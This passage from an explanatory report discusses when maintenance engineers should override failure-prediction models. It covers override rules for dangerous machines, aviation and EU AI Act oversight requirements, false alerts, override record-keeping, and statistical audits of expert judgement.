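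Field experiments suggest that how much people improve a model's predictions depends on the kind of case. In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) studied demand forecasts for about 1,888 products that a large consumer-goods company supplied to a Chinese online retailer. They compared forecasts made by the algorithm alone with those where people intervened only in the main steps and those where people took part in every step. People helped most with long-range forecasts when uncertainty was low, and least with short-term forecasts when uncertainty was high. Revilla and colleagues matched products by features such as price and turnover to make the comparison fair, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

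The effect of the time horizon makes sense for a pump, because current sensor readings are a good guide to the next few days, while a planned change of duty may matter more two months ahead. The effect of uncertainty is more surprising, because one might expect people to be most useful when the algorithm's predictions are uncertain. It also seems to conflict with the spare-parts experiment by Kesavan and colleagues, in which products with little historical data were among those that gained most from human adjustments.

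A possible explanation is that a lack of data and unpredictable demand are different problems. An experienced person may know how a new product compares with older ones, but nobody can anticipate random swings in demand, and trying to only adds errors. Likewise, an engineer may improve failure predictions for a newly installed type of pump, but not predictions of failures that give no warning.

Human overrides don't always reduce quality. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank and found that investment advice was no worse when a banker had the final say over the AI's output. This isn't evidence of complementarity, which would require the advice to be better with the banker involved.

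The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Of the earlier hundred pumps with a predicted risk of 20%, sixteen have metal flakes in their oil. An engineer who followed the model alone would leave all hundred running, at a cost of 200,000. Half of the sixteen are going to fail, so repairing those sixteen reduces the total to 168,000. Using her judgement with the model therefore saves 32,000, and she overrules it on fewer than one pump in six.

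The other 84 pumps have a risk of about 14%, so repairing one of them costs about 1,600 more on average than leaving it alone. If the engineer also repaired 21 of them on unfounded hunches, she would lose the whole saving. She should therefore seldom overrule the model, but the plant should still allow her to.

### What a maintenance team can check beforehand

A team can test for most of these conditions before it changes how it makes decisions. It should first compare how well the engineer and the model each do alone, measured by cost on the same past machines. If the model is much better, the engineer should start from its estimate and adjust it only for information the model doesn't have. If the engineer is better, evidence from other tasks suggests that she can also judge when to use the model, so the team can give her more freedom.

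To find out whether the expert adds anything to the model's predictions, the team can have her rate machines before she sees them, then check whether her ratings distinguish machines that fail from machines that don't, among those with about the same predicted risk. If they do, she has evidence that the model lacks, or makes better use of evidence they share. Her overall accuracy doesn't show this. Alur and colleagues tested the emergency-room doctors' decisions in the same way. In a similar test, the radiologists gave higher probabilities to patients who had the condition than to patients who didn't, at each level of the AI's prediction.

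The overlap is harder to measure, but a team can estimate it roughly if some machines have run to failure. Amin and colleagues define it by how far the model's errors follow the person's. If the model's estimate of remaining life is on average 5 days too long when the engineer's is 10 days too long, the overlap is about one half. Few plants let enough machines fail to calculate this precisely. Instead, the engineer can write down her reasons for twenty estimates, and a colleague can count how many of those reasons already appear in the input statement.

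The team also needs to know how the engineer handles a prediction when she has no extra information. It can show her the sensor readings and predictions for past machines, without notes or a chance to inspect them. If the model is known to read those sensors better than she does, she should leave nearly every prediction unchanged. If she keeps changing them, she is relying on her own reading of data the model already has, and will probably do the same on the shop floor.

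Seniority is a poor guide to which engineers will do better with a model. Agarwal and colleagues found that 48% of their radiologists became more accurate with the AI, and they cite follow-up research in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would gain. Radiologists with a realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. Managers can check for this by asking engineers how many of their last twenty judgements they think were right and comparing the answers with the records.

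Finally, the private information has to arrive in time to affect the decision. A team with few records can check whether anyone noticed a sign before each of last year's breakdowns that the model didn't use, and whether there was still time to act on it. People remember warning signs more easily after a breakdown, so the team should ask the same questions about pumps that kept running. If such signs were rare, or just as common in the pumps that kept running, having an engineer review every prediction probably isn't worth the time.

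## Rules for overriding the model and checks on whether overrides help

If a pump failure would only cost money, the plant can let the engineer override the model when she sees fit and check later whether her overrides saved money. When a failure could injure someone, as with a pump that carries a toxic liquid, the plant should decide in advance whether the engineer's judgement or the model's prediction takes precedence, because someone could be hurt before a later check finds that an override was wrong.

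### Who may overrule whom

For a dangerous machine, a cautious rule lets either the engineer or the model trigger a repair, but lets neither cancel one alone. Suppose each catches 80% of dangerous faults. If they miss faults for unrelated reasons, only 4% go undetected. If they work from the same readings, they will often miss the same faults, and up to 20% go undetected. The rule also causes more needless stops. If each raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy machines, again for unrelated reasons, the plant stops 19% of them.

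An override can bring a repair forward or postpone it. A mistaken early repair wastes up to 3,000 and exposes the pump to any faults the crew introduces while opening it, whereas a mistaken postponement leaves people working next to a machine that is about to fail. The engineer should therefore be free to bring a repair forward, but postponing one should require approval from someone who can judge the machine's condition and isn't responsible for the production target.

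Repairing one machine early can delay work on another. If the crew has time for only one job today and an engineer moves a pump to the front of the queue, another machine has to wait. If that machine's failure could injure someone, the swap needs the same approval as any other postponement.

A plant could write the rules down like this:

| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Stop a machine because of immediate danger | Anyone |
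| Repair earlier than the model's output implies | The engineer, if no safety-related job has to wait |
| Postpone a repair when a failure would only cost money | The engineer, who records her reason |
| Postpone a repair when a failure could injure someone | The engineer and an independent approver together |
| Run past a mandatory inspection limit | Nobody in the plant, without the consent of the responsible authority |

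The rules also need a time limit for deciding whether to override the model. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes power-grid control rooms where operational rules name a lead operator beforehand and each decision has a "last time to decide". This is the deadline for finishing the action minus the time the action takes. If a pump repair takes eight hours and the crew must finish by 18:00, the last time to decide is 10:00. If nobody has approved a postponement by then, the repair should go ahead.

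Approval also has to be quick enough for people to use it. Herrmann (2026) points out in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. If approval takes a day, the night shift may postpone repairs without telling anyone, so nobody reviews or records the decision.

### Why a low prediction does not extend an inspection limit

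A regulator or an approved maintenance programme may require an inspection every 500 running hours. If the model estimates a 1% risk of failure at 480 hours, the inspection is still due at 500.

One reason is that the model may predict a different kind of failure. The inspection may be meant to find cracks that don't affect vibration or oil temperature until shortly before the part breaks.

A plant can't show from its own records that a risk is very low. If it observes *n* machine-months without a dangerous failure, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, only monthly risks above about 3 / *n*. Running 140 pumps for a year gives 1,680 pump-months, so even with no dangerous failures, the monthly risk per pump could still be as high as about 1 in 560. To show that the risk is below 1 in 100,000, the plant would need about 300,000 pump-months without a dangerous failure. A well-calibrated model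 doesn't solve this problem, because nobody can check its calibration for events that hardly ever happen.

### Aviation rules and the EU AI Act

Aviation has a formal way to replace an inspection with monitoring. *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022, last updated December 2025), from the US regulator FAA, gives guidance to operators who want to use sensor data and analysis to judge whether an aircraft is fit to fly. According to AIN's *FAA Issues Guidance for Aircraft Health Programs* (2022), it shows commercial operators how to get authorisation to meet maintenance requirements this way. The authorisation, called D302, is optional. An airline without it can use a failure model to schedule extra work, but not to skip a required check.

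The first approved uses are modest. Boeing lists tyre pressure monitoring, brake wear assessments and fuel filter checks as the initial tasks for its 787. Sensors can measure all of these fairly directly, so the results are much easier to verify than a forecast of a rare crack. SAE International's *ARP7122 Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (2025) sets out a general process and checklist for such approvals, based on the principle that monitoring must be more trustworthy when a failure would have more serious consequences.

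EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is still developing its rules for AI. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering AI that assists people and AI that collaborates with them, and it planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). An EASA rulemaking document includes maintenance organisations among those affected. The specifications will apply to maintenance tools only once EASA adopts them for that area.

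The proposal responds to the EU AI Act. Article 14, on human oversight, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. For aircraft, the Act works through aviation law instead, so EASA is writing its own specifications.

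The high-risk duties probably don't apply to a model that only times repairs to a factory pump to save money. They might apply from the first date to a model that helps protect a public water supply, so a waterworks should get legal advice before buying one.

### False alerts

A plant that lets staff dismiss alerts has to expect many of them to be false. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reports that aircraft maintenance companies are adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk.

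The problem arises even with a good model, because failures are rare. Suppose that 10 of an airline's 1,000 valves will fail next month. A model that flags 9 of those 10 and only 5% of the healthy valves issues about 59 alerts, of which about 50 are false. A mechanic who investigates ten alerts has about a one-in-five chance that all ten are false.

False alerts alone are not a reason for the airline to ignore the model. If replacing a valve costs 3,000 and a failure in service costs 60,000, the break-even risk is 5%, so an alert that is right 15% of the time easily justifies a replacement. For the pump, which has a break-even risk of 30%, an equally accurate alert would justify at most an inspection. Crews should know in advance what share of alerts to expect to be false, or they may mistake a normal run of false alerts for a broken system.

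Boeing notes that the industry has no standards covering an alert from start to finish, and that the parties involved may have different interests. A supplier that advertises how many failures it caught will favour a low alert threshold, while a workshop that pays for the removals will favour a high one. An airline comparing two suppliers should therefore ask each for the share of failures it caught and the share of its alerts that were correct, over the same period and for the same parts.

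Herrmann describes two strategies for dealing with imperfect AI. An organisation can use only systems of proven reliability, or it can accept less reliable ones and rely on strict human oversight. The second choice makes sense only if the organisation keeps checking whether the oversight works, which requires a record of overrides.

### What to record

An override record needs at least five fields. The examples below are both for pumps with the usual costs:

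| Field | A repair brought forward | A repair postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 20% within 30 days | 40% within 30 days |
| Decision | Repair today | Wait for the overhaul in 30 days |
| Fact relied on | Metal flakes in the oil | New bearing fitted yesterday |
| Is the fact an input? | No | Yes, but the data end before the repair |
| Outcome, or condition of the removed part | Deep crack in the bearing | Still running after 30 days |

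The engineer should fill in the first four fields before anyone knows the outcome, so that hindsight can't affect them. The record should also include the time and the model's version, because a later version may give the same pump a different figure.

The fourth field helps to show whether the engineer has information the model lacks or is counting the same evidence twice. If she writes "hot oil" and the model had a correct, current temperature reading, she has probably counted the heat twice. A yes or no isn't enough, because the model can take repairs as an input and still be missing a particular repair, as it was with the new bearing.

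The plant also needs a short record of cases in which the engineer looked at a machine and agreed with the model. Otherwise it can't compare the machines where she overrode the model with those where she didn't.

### What a repair hides

Nobody learns whether a repaired pump would have failed, so every early repair can look like a success, while everyone sees when a postponed repair ends in a breakdown. An engineer who learns only from these visible outcomes will tend to become too cautious.

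The same gap affects an audit of postponements. Suppose a plant's experts review 180 machines that the model flags for repair, with an average predicted risk of 40%. They postpone 60 of the repairs and carry out the other 120. Of the 60 machines whose repairs were postponed, 15 fail within the 30 days. To find out whether the experts chose well, the plant also needs to know how many of the other 120 would have failed without repair, and it can only estimate that number.

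Removed parts provide the most direct evidence. A fitter can examine each old bearing, preferably without knowing the prediction or the expert's reason, and compare it with bearings from pumps that did break down. Some will be hard to judge. If 45 of the 120 were clearly about to fail, 50 were clearly sound and 25 were unclear, between 45 and 70 would have failed. Adding the 15 known failures gives 60 to 85 out of 180, or 33% to 47%. This range is wide, but it includes the model's 40% and would rule out a true risk of 25%.

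The plant could also create a comparison group by postponing some repairs at random, where a failure would endanger nobody. Leaving a machine with a 40% failure risk unrepaired costs 1,000 more on average than repairing it. The extra cost falls to about 300 per machine at a 33% risk, which is closer to the break-even point.

A late parts delivery can postpone a repair that the experts wanted, and the machine's outcome shows what happens without a prompt repair. Comparing delayed machines with those repaired on time is fair only if the reason for the delay is unrelated to the machine's condition. If the stores manager chased deliveries harder for the pumps that sounded worst, the delayed pumps would be in better condition than the rest.

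Statistical methods for causal questions try to make up for the missing comparison group. One common method gives more weight to the kinds of machine that experts seldom left running. Suppose that 120 of the 180 machines made a grinding noise and 60 were quiet:

| | Noisy | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Machines reviewed | 120 | 60 |
| Repairs postponed | 10 | 50 |
| Failures among the postponed | 5 | 10 |
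| Machines that each postponed one stands for | 12 | 1.2 |
| Estimated failures if nobody had repaired any | 60 | 12 |

The estimate is 72 failures out of 180, or 40%, although only 25% of the postponed machines failed. The estimate depends heavily on the 10 noisy machines, because one more failure among them would have raised it by 12 failures.

The method works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if every kind of machine had some chance of each treatment. If the experts had noted nothing about the noise, the calculation would have been impossible. If they had repaired every noisy machine, there would have been no unrepaired noisy machines to give extra weight to. Vanderschueren and colleagues make the same two assumptions in their work on service contracts, though their method is more elaborate. They use one neural network to generate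 the outcomes that nobody observed and train another on the completed records.

This is another reason to record the fact behind each override. A private observation makes an ordinary comparison misleading, but the analyst can account for it if the expert writes it down.

### An audit of 60 postponed repairs

The 60 postponed machines had an average predicted risk of 40%, so the plant should have expected 24 to fail, but only 15 did. As with the pump, every machine has an overhaul due in 30 days, so each postponement saves the full 3,000 cost of a repair.

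| | If the model had been right about these 60 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 24 | 15 |
| Saved on repairs | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Cost of failures | 240,000 | 150,000 |
| Net result of postponing | Loss of 60,000 | Saving of 30,000 |

The break-even count is 180,000 / 10,000, or 18 failures. With 15, the experts saved 30,000 compared with following the model.

That assumes the overhaul will happen. If the experts had only postponed the repairs, and a repair lasts 30 months, each postponement would have saved about 100. The 60 postponements would have saved 6,000, and the 15 failures would have cost an extra 105,000. An auditor should therefore check that the postponed repairs were removed from the schedule, not moved to the next month.

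Luck could explain part of the result. The observed failure rate is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 37%. Over 60 postponements, that range means anything from a saving of about 85,000 to a loss of about 43,000. If the true risk had been 40%, the chance of 15 or fewer failures would have been only about 1%, so the model's figure was very probably too high for these machines. At the break-even risk of 30%, that chance would have been 24%. The audit is therefore good evidence that the postponed machines were safer than predicted, but only weak evidence that postponing them was profitable as a policy.

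If the failure rate stayed at 25%, the plant would need about 290 postponements before the interval excluded 30%. It would need more if failures came in clusters, for example because several machines had bearings from the same bad batch.

Even a clear difference between 15 and 24 may say nothing about the experts. The model may simply overstate the risk of every machine in this range:

| | Well-calibrated model | Model that overstates risk |
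|---|---|---|
| Failures among the 60 postponed | 15 (25%) | 15 (25%) |
| Would have failed among the 120 repaired | 57 (48%) | 30 (25%) |
| Total for all 180 | 72 (40%) | 45 (25%) |

With the well-calibrated model, the experts picked out the safer machines. With the other model, choosing 60 machines at random would have achieved the same result as the experts' selection. The plant would still have saved 30,000 by postponing those 60, but it would have saved 90,000 by postponing all 180, so in that case correcting the model would be worth more than the experts' selection.

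The opposite error can hide real skill. Suppose the model puts the risk at 40% when the true risk for the whole group is 60%, and 26 of the 60 postponed machines fail. That looks slightly worse than the 24 failures the model predicted, but about 36 would have failed if the 60 machines had been chosen at random. The experts chose well, but postponing the repairs still lost the plant 80,000 because they trusted the model's overall risk estimate.

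Calibration is hard to check in this range because staff repair most machines with a high predicted risk. The machines left running are mainly those the experts considered safe, so comparing predictions with outcomes for them alone will make the model look too pessimistic even when it isn't. The auditor needs the removed parts, random delays or reweighted records to find out which column of the table applies.

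Sorting the overrides by reason can reveal more than the total does. Suppose that in 40 of the 60 cases the experts relied on a fact that the model lacked, and in 20 they relied on one that it had already used:

| Fact relied on | Postponements | Failures | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the prediction | 40 | 6 (15%) | Saving of 60,000 |
| Already in the prediction | 20 | 9 (45%) | Loss of 30,000 |

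The practical response would be to keep allowing overrides of the first kind and question the second. But both groups are small, and an auditor who sorts the cases in enough ways will find a group that looks bad by chance. It is safer to choose the categories before looking at the outcomes. Averages can mislead in maintenance planning too. In the simulation by Vanderschueren and colleagues, giving every machine the same schedule, based on the average effect of maintenance, cost 24% more than the ideal. Schedules based on the estimated effect for each machine cost 7% more.

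### Testing whether experts distinguish cases that look the same to the model

Unlike an audit of costs, a test of the experts' knowledge need not depend on the model's calibration. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether experts can tell apart cases that have identical inputs. No model that uses only those inputs can do this, so an expert who succeeds must be using other information.

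The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases with the same values on every input, or as nearly the same as possible.
2. Count the errors in the experts' real decisions.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two decisions, then count the errors again. Repeat this for the whole dataset many times.
4. If the real decisions have fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled ones, the experts probably used information outside the inputs.

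A pair of pumps with identical readings helps show whether the engineer's judgement adds information only if she considers just one of them dangerous and exactly one fails. Swapping her judgements of the two pumps would make them worse if the one she chose failed, and better if the other one did. If she has no information beyond the readings, she should be right in about half of such pairs.

The test case involved the emergency-room doctors and the nine-input risk score for internal bleeding mentioned earlier, and covered 3,617 patients. The doctors could also ask about things the score leaves out, such as whether a patient took blood thinners.

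| Pairs of patients | Swaps that would make the decisions worse | Swaps that would make them better | Chance of a result this good without extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 6% |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | Under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | Under 0.1% |

With 1,000 pairs, the doctors were right in 42 of the 44 that mattered. Overall, only 55% of their decisions matched what the patient turned out to need, compared with 79% for a rule that admitted patients with a score above 7. But the rule missed 27% of the patients who came to harm, while the doctors missed about 1% because they admitted nearly everyone. Replacing the doctors because the rule was more accurate would have lost knowledge that only they had.

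Passing the test doesn't guarantee a large improvement. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur and colleagues added the doctors' decisions to a predictor built from the same inputs. The average squared error on new patients fell only from 0.144 to 0.136, which could be due to chance. They then let the doctors decide for just one of seven groups of similar patients and automated the other 86% of decisions. Among patients who didn't need admission, the share admitted fell from 77% to 54%. But the scheme identified only 97.4% of the patients who came to harm, and guidelines call for at least 99%. A plant with a safety limit would have to reject a scheme that missed it, however much money the scheme saved.

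Exact pairs become rare when a model has many inputs, so in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur and colleagues group cases that a chosen set of models can't usefully separate. They compared radiologists with eight leading algorithms on 500 chest X-rays. In 148 of the X-rays, all eight algorithms detected a collapsed lung. Among the patients in that group who didn't have one, three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19%, but they also missed 16%, 27% and 7% of the real cases. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no private information in the strict sense and must have seen something in the images that the algorithms had not. An engineer's opinion about a pump may therefore still add something when several failure models agree, especially if the models learned from similar data.

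The test is harder in a plant because it needs many cases. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs of patients were informative, and even with 100 pairs the result was unclear. A plant with 200 recorded judgements will probably not get a firm answer.

The test also needs outcomes that don't depend on the decision. In the hospital, a different specialist decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment, and records showed whether discharged patients came back, so both groups had a usable outcome. In maintenance, however, a repair changes whether the pump fails. Alur and colleagues call this an important limitation of their method. The plant can partly avoid it by asking the engineer to rate machines that will keep running whatever she says, or by using the condition of removed parts as the outcome. They also warn that a failed test does not mean a plant should automate the decision, since it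 may want a person in charge for other reasons, such as accountability.

### When an override reason becomes an input

If the same reason keeps appearing in the override records, and the overrides based on it turn out well, the developer should consider making it an input to the model. For the grinding noise, the plant could fit a microphone that records every start-up. From the day the new model goes live, the experts have to stop adjusting for the noise themselves.

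Suppose a pump's other readings imply a 10% risk of failure, and the noise doubles the odds. The old model shows 10%, and the engineer correctly raises it to 18%. The new model already accounts for the noise and shows 18%. If the engineer doubles the odds again out of habit, she gets 31%, which is just above the break-even risk, and spends 3,000 on a repair when waiting would have cost 1,800 on average. She also shouldn't lower the prediction after a quiet start-up, because the model accounts for the lack of noise too.

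The plant therefore has to update the input statement at the same time as the model. It should move the noise from "not in the 20%: adjust" to "already in the 20%: do not adjust", and add the date and the model's version. Engineers could easily miss a revised document on a shared drive, so the screen should also show the change for the first few weeks. If engineers choose their reason from a list, the software can prompt anyone who selects "grinding noise" to say whether they heard something the microphone would have missed, such as a noise that began after the start-up recording ended.

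The plant should begin a new audit period with each new version of the model. Overrides for grinding may have saved money under the old version and lose money under the new one, and a combined total would hide the change. Any formula that scales the experts' adjustments also needs new data, because its old data show how well they corrected the old version.

The engineer can't assume that the microphone replaces her own listening until the developer has shown that it works. It may pick up the neighbouring pump, or the training data may contain too few noisy pumps for the model to learn much from the sound. The developer can run the new version alongside the old one for a few months and compare its predictions for noisy pumps with the engineers' adjusted figures and with what the fitters find. The evidence EASA expects for AI in aviation includes monitoring and change management. No regulator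 is likely to ask for such evidence for a factory pump, so the plant has to make somebody responsible for the update.
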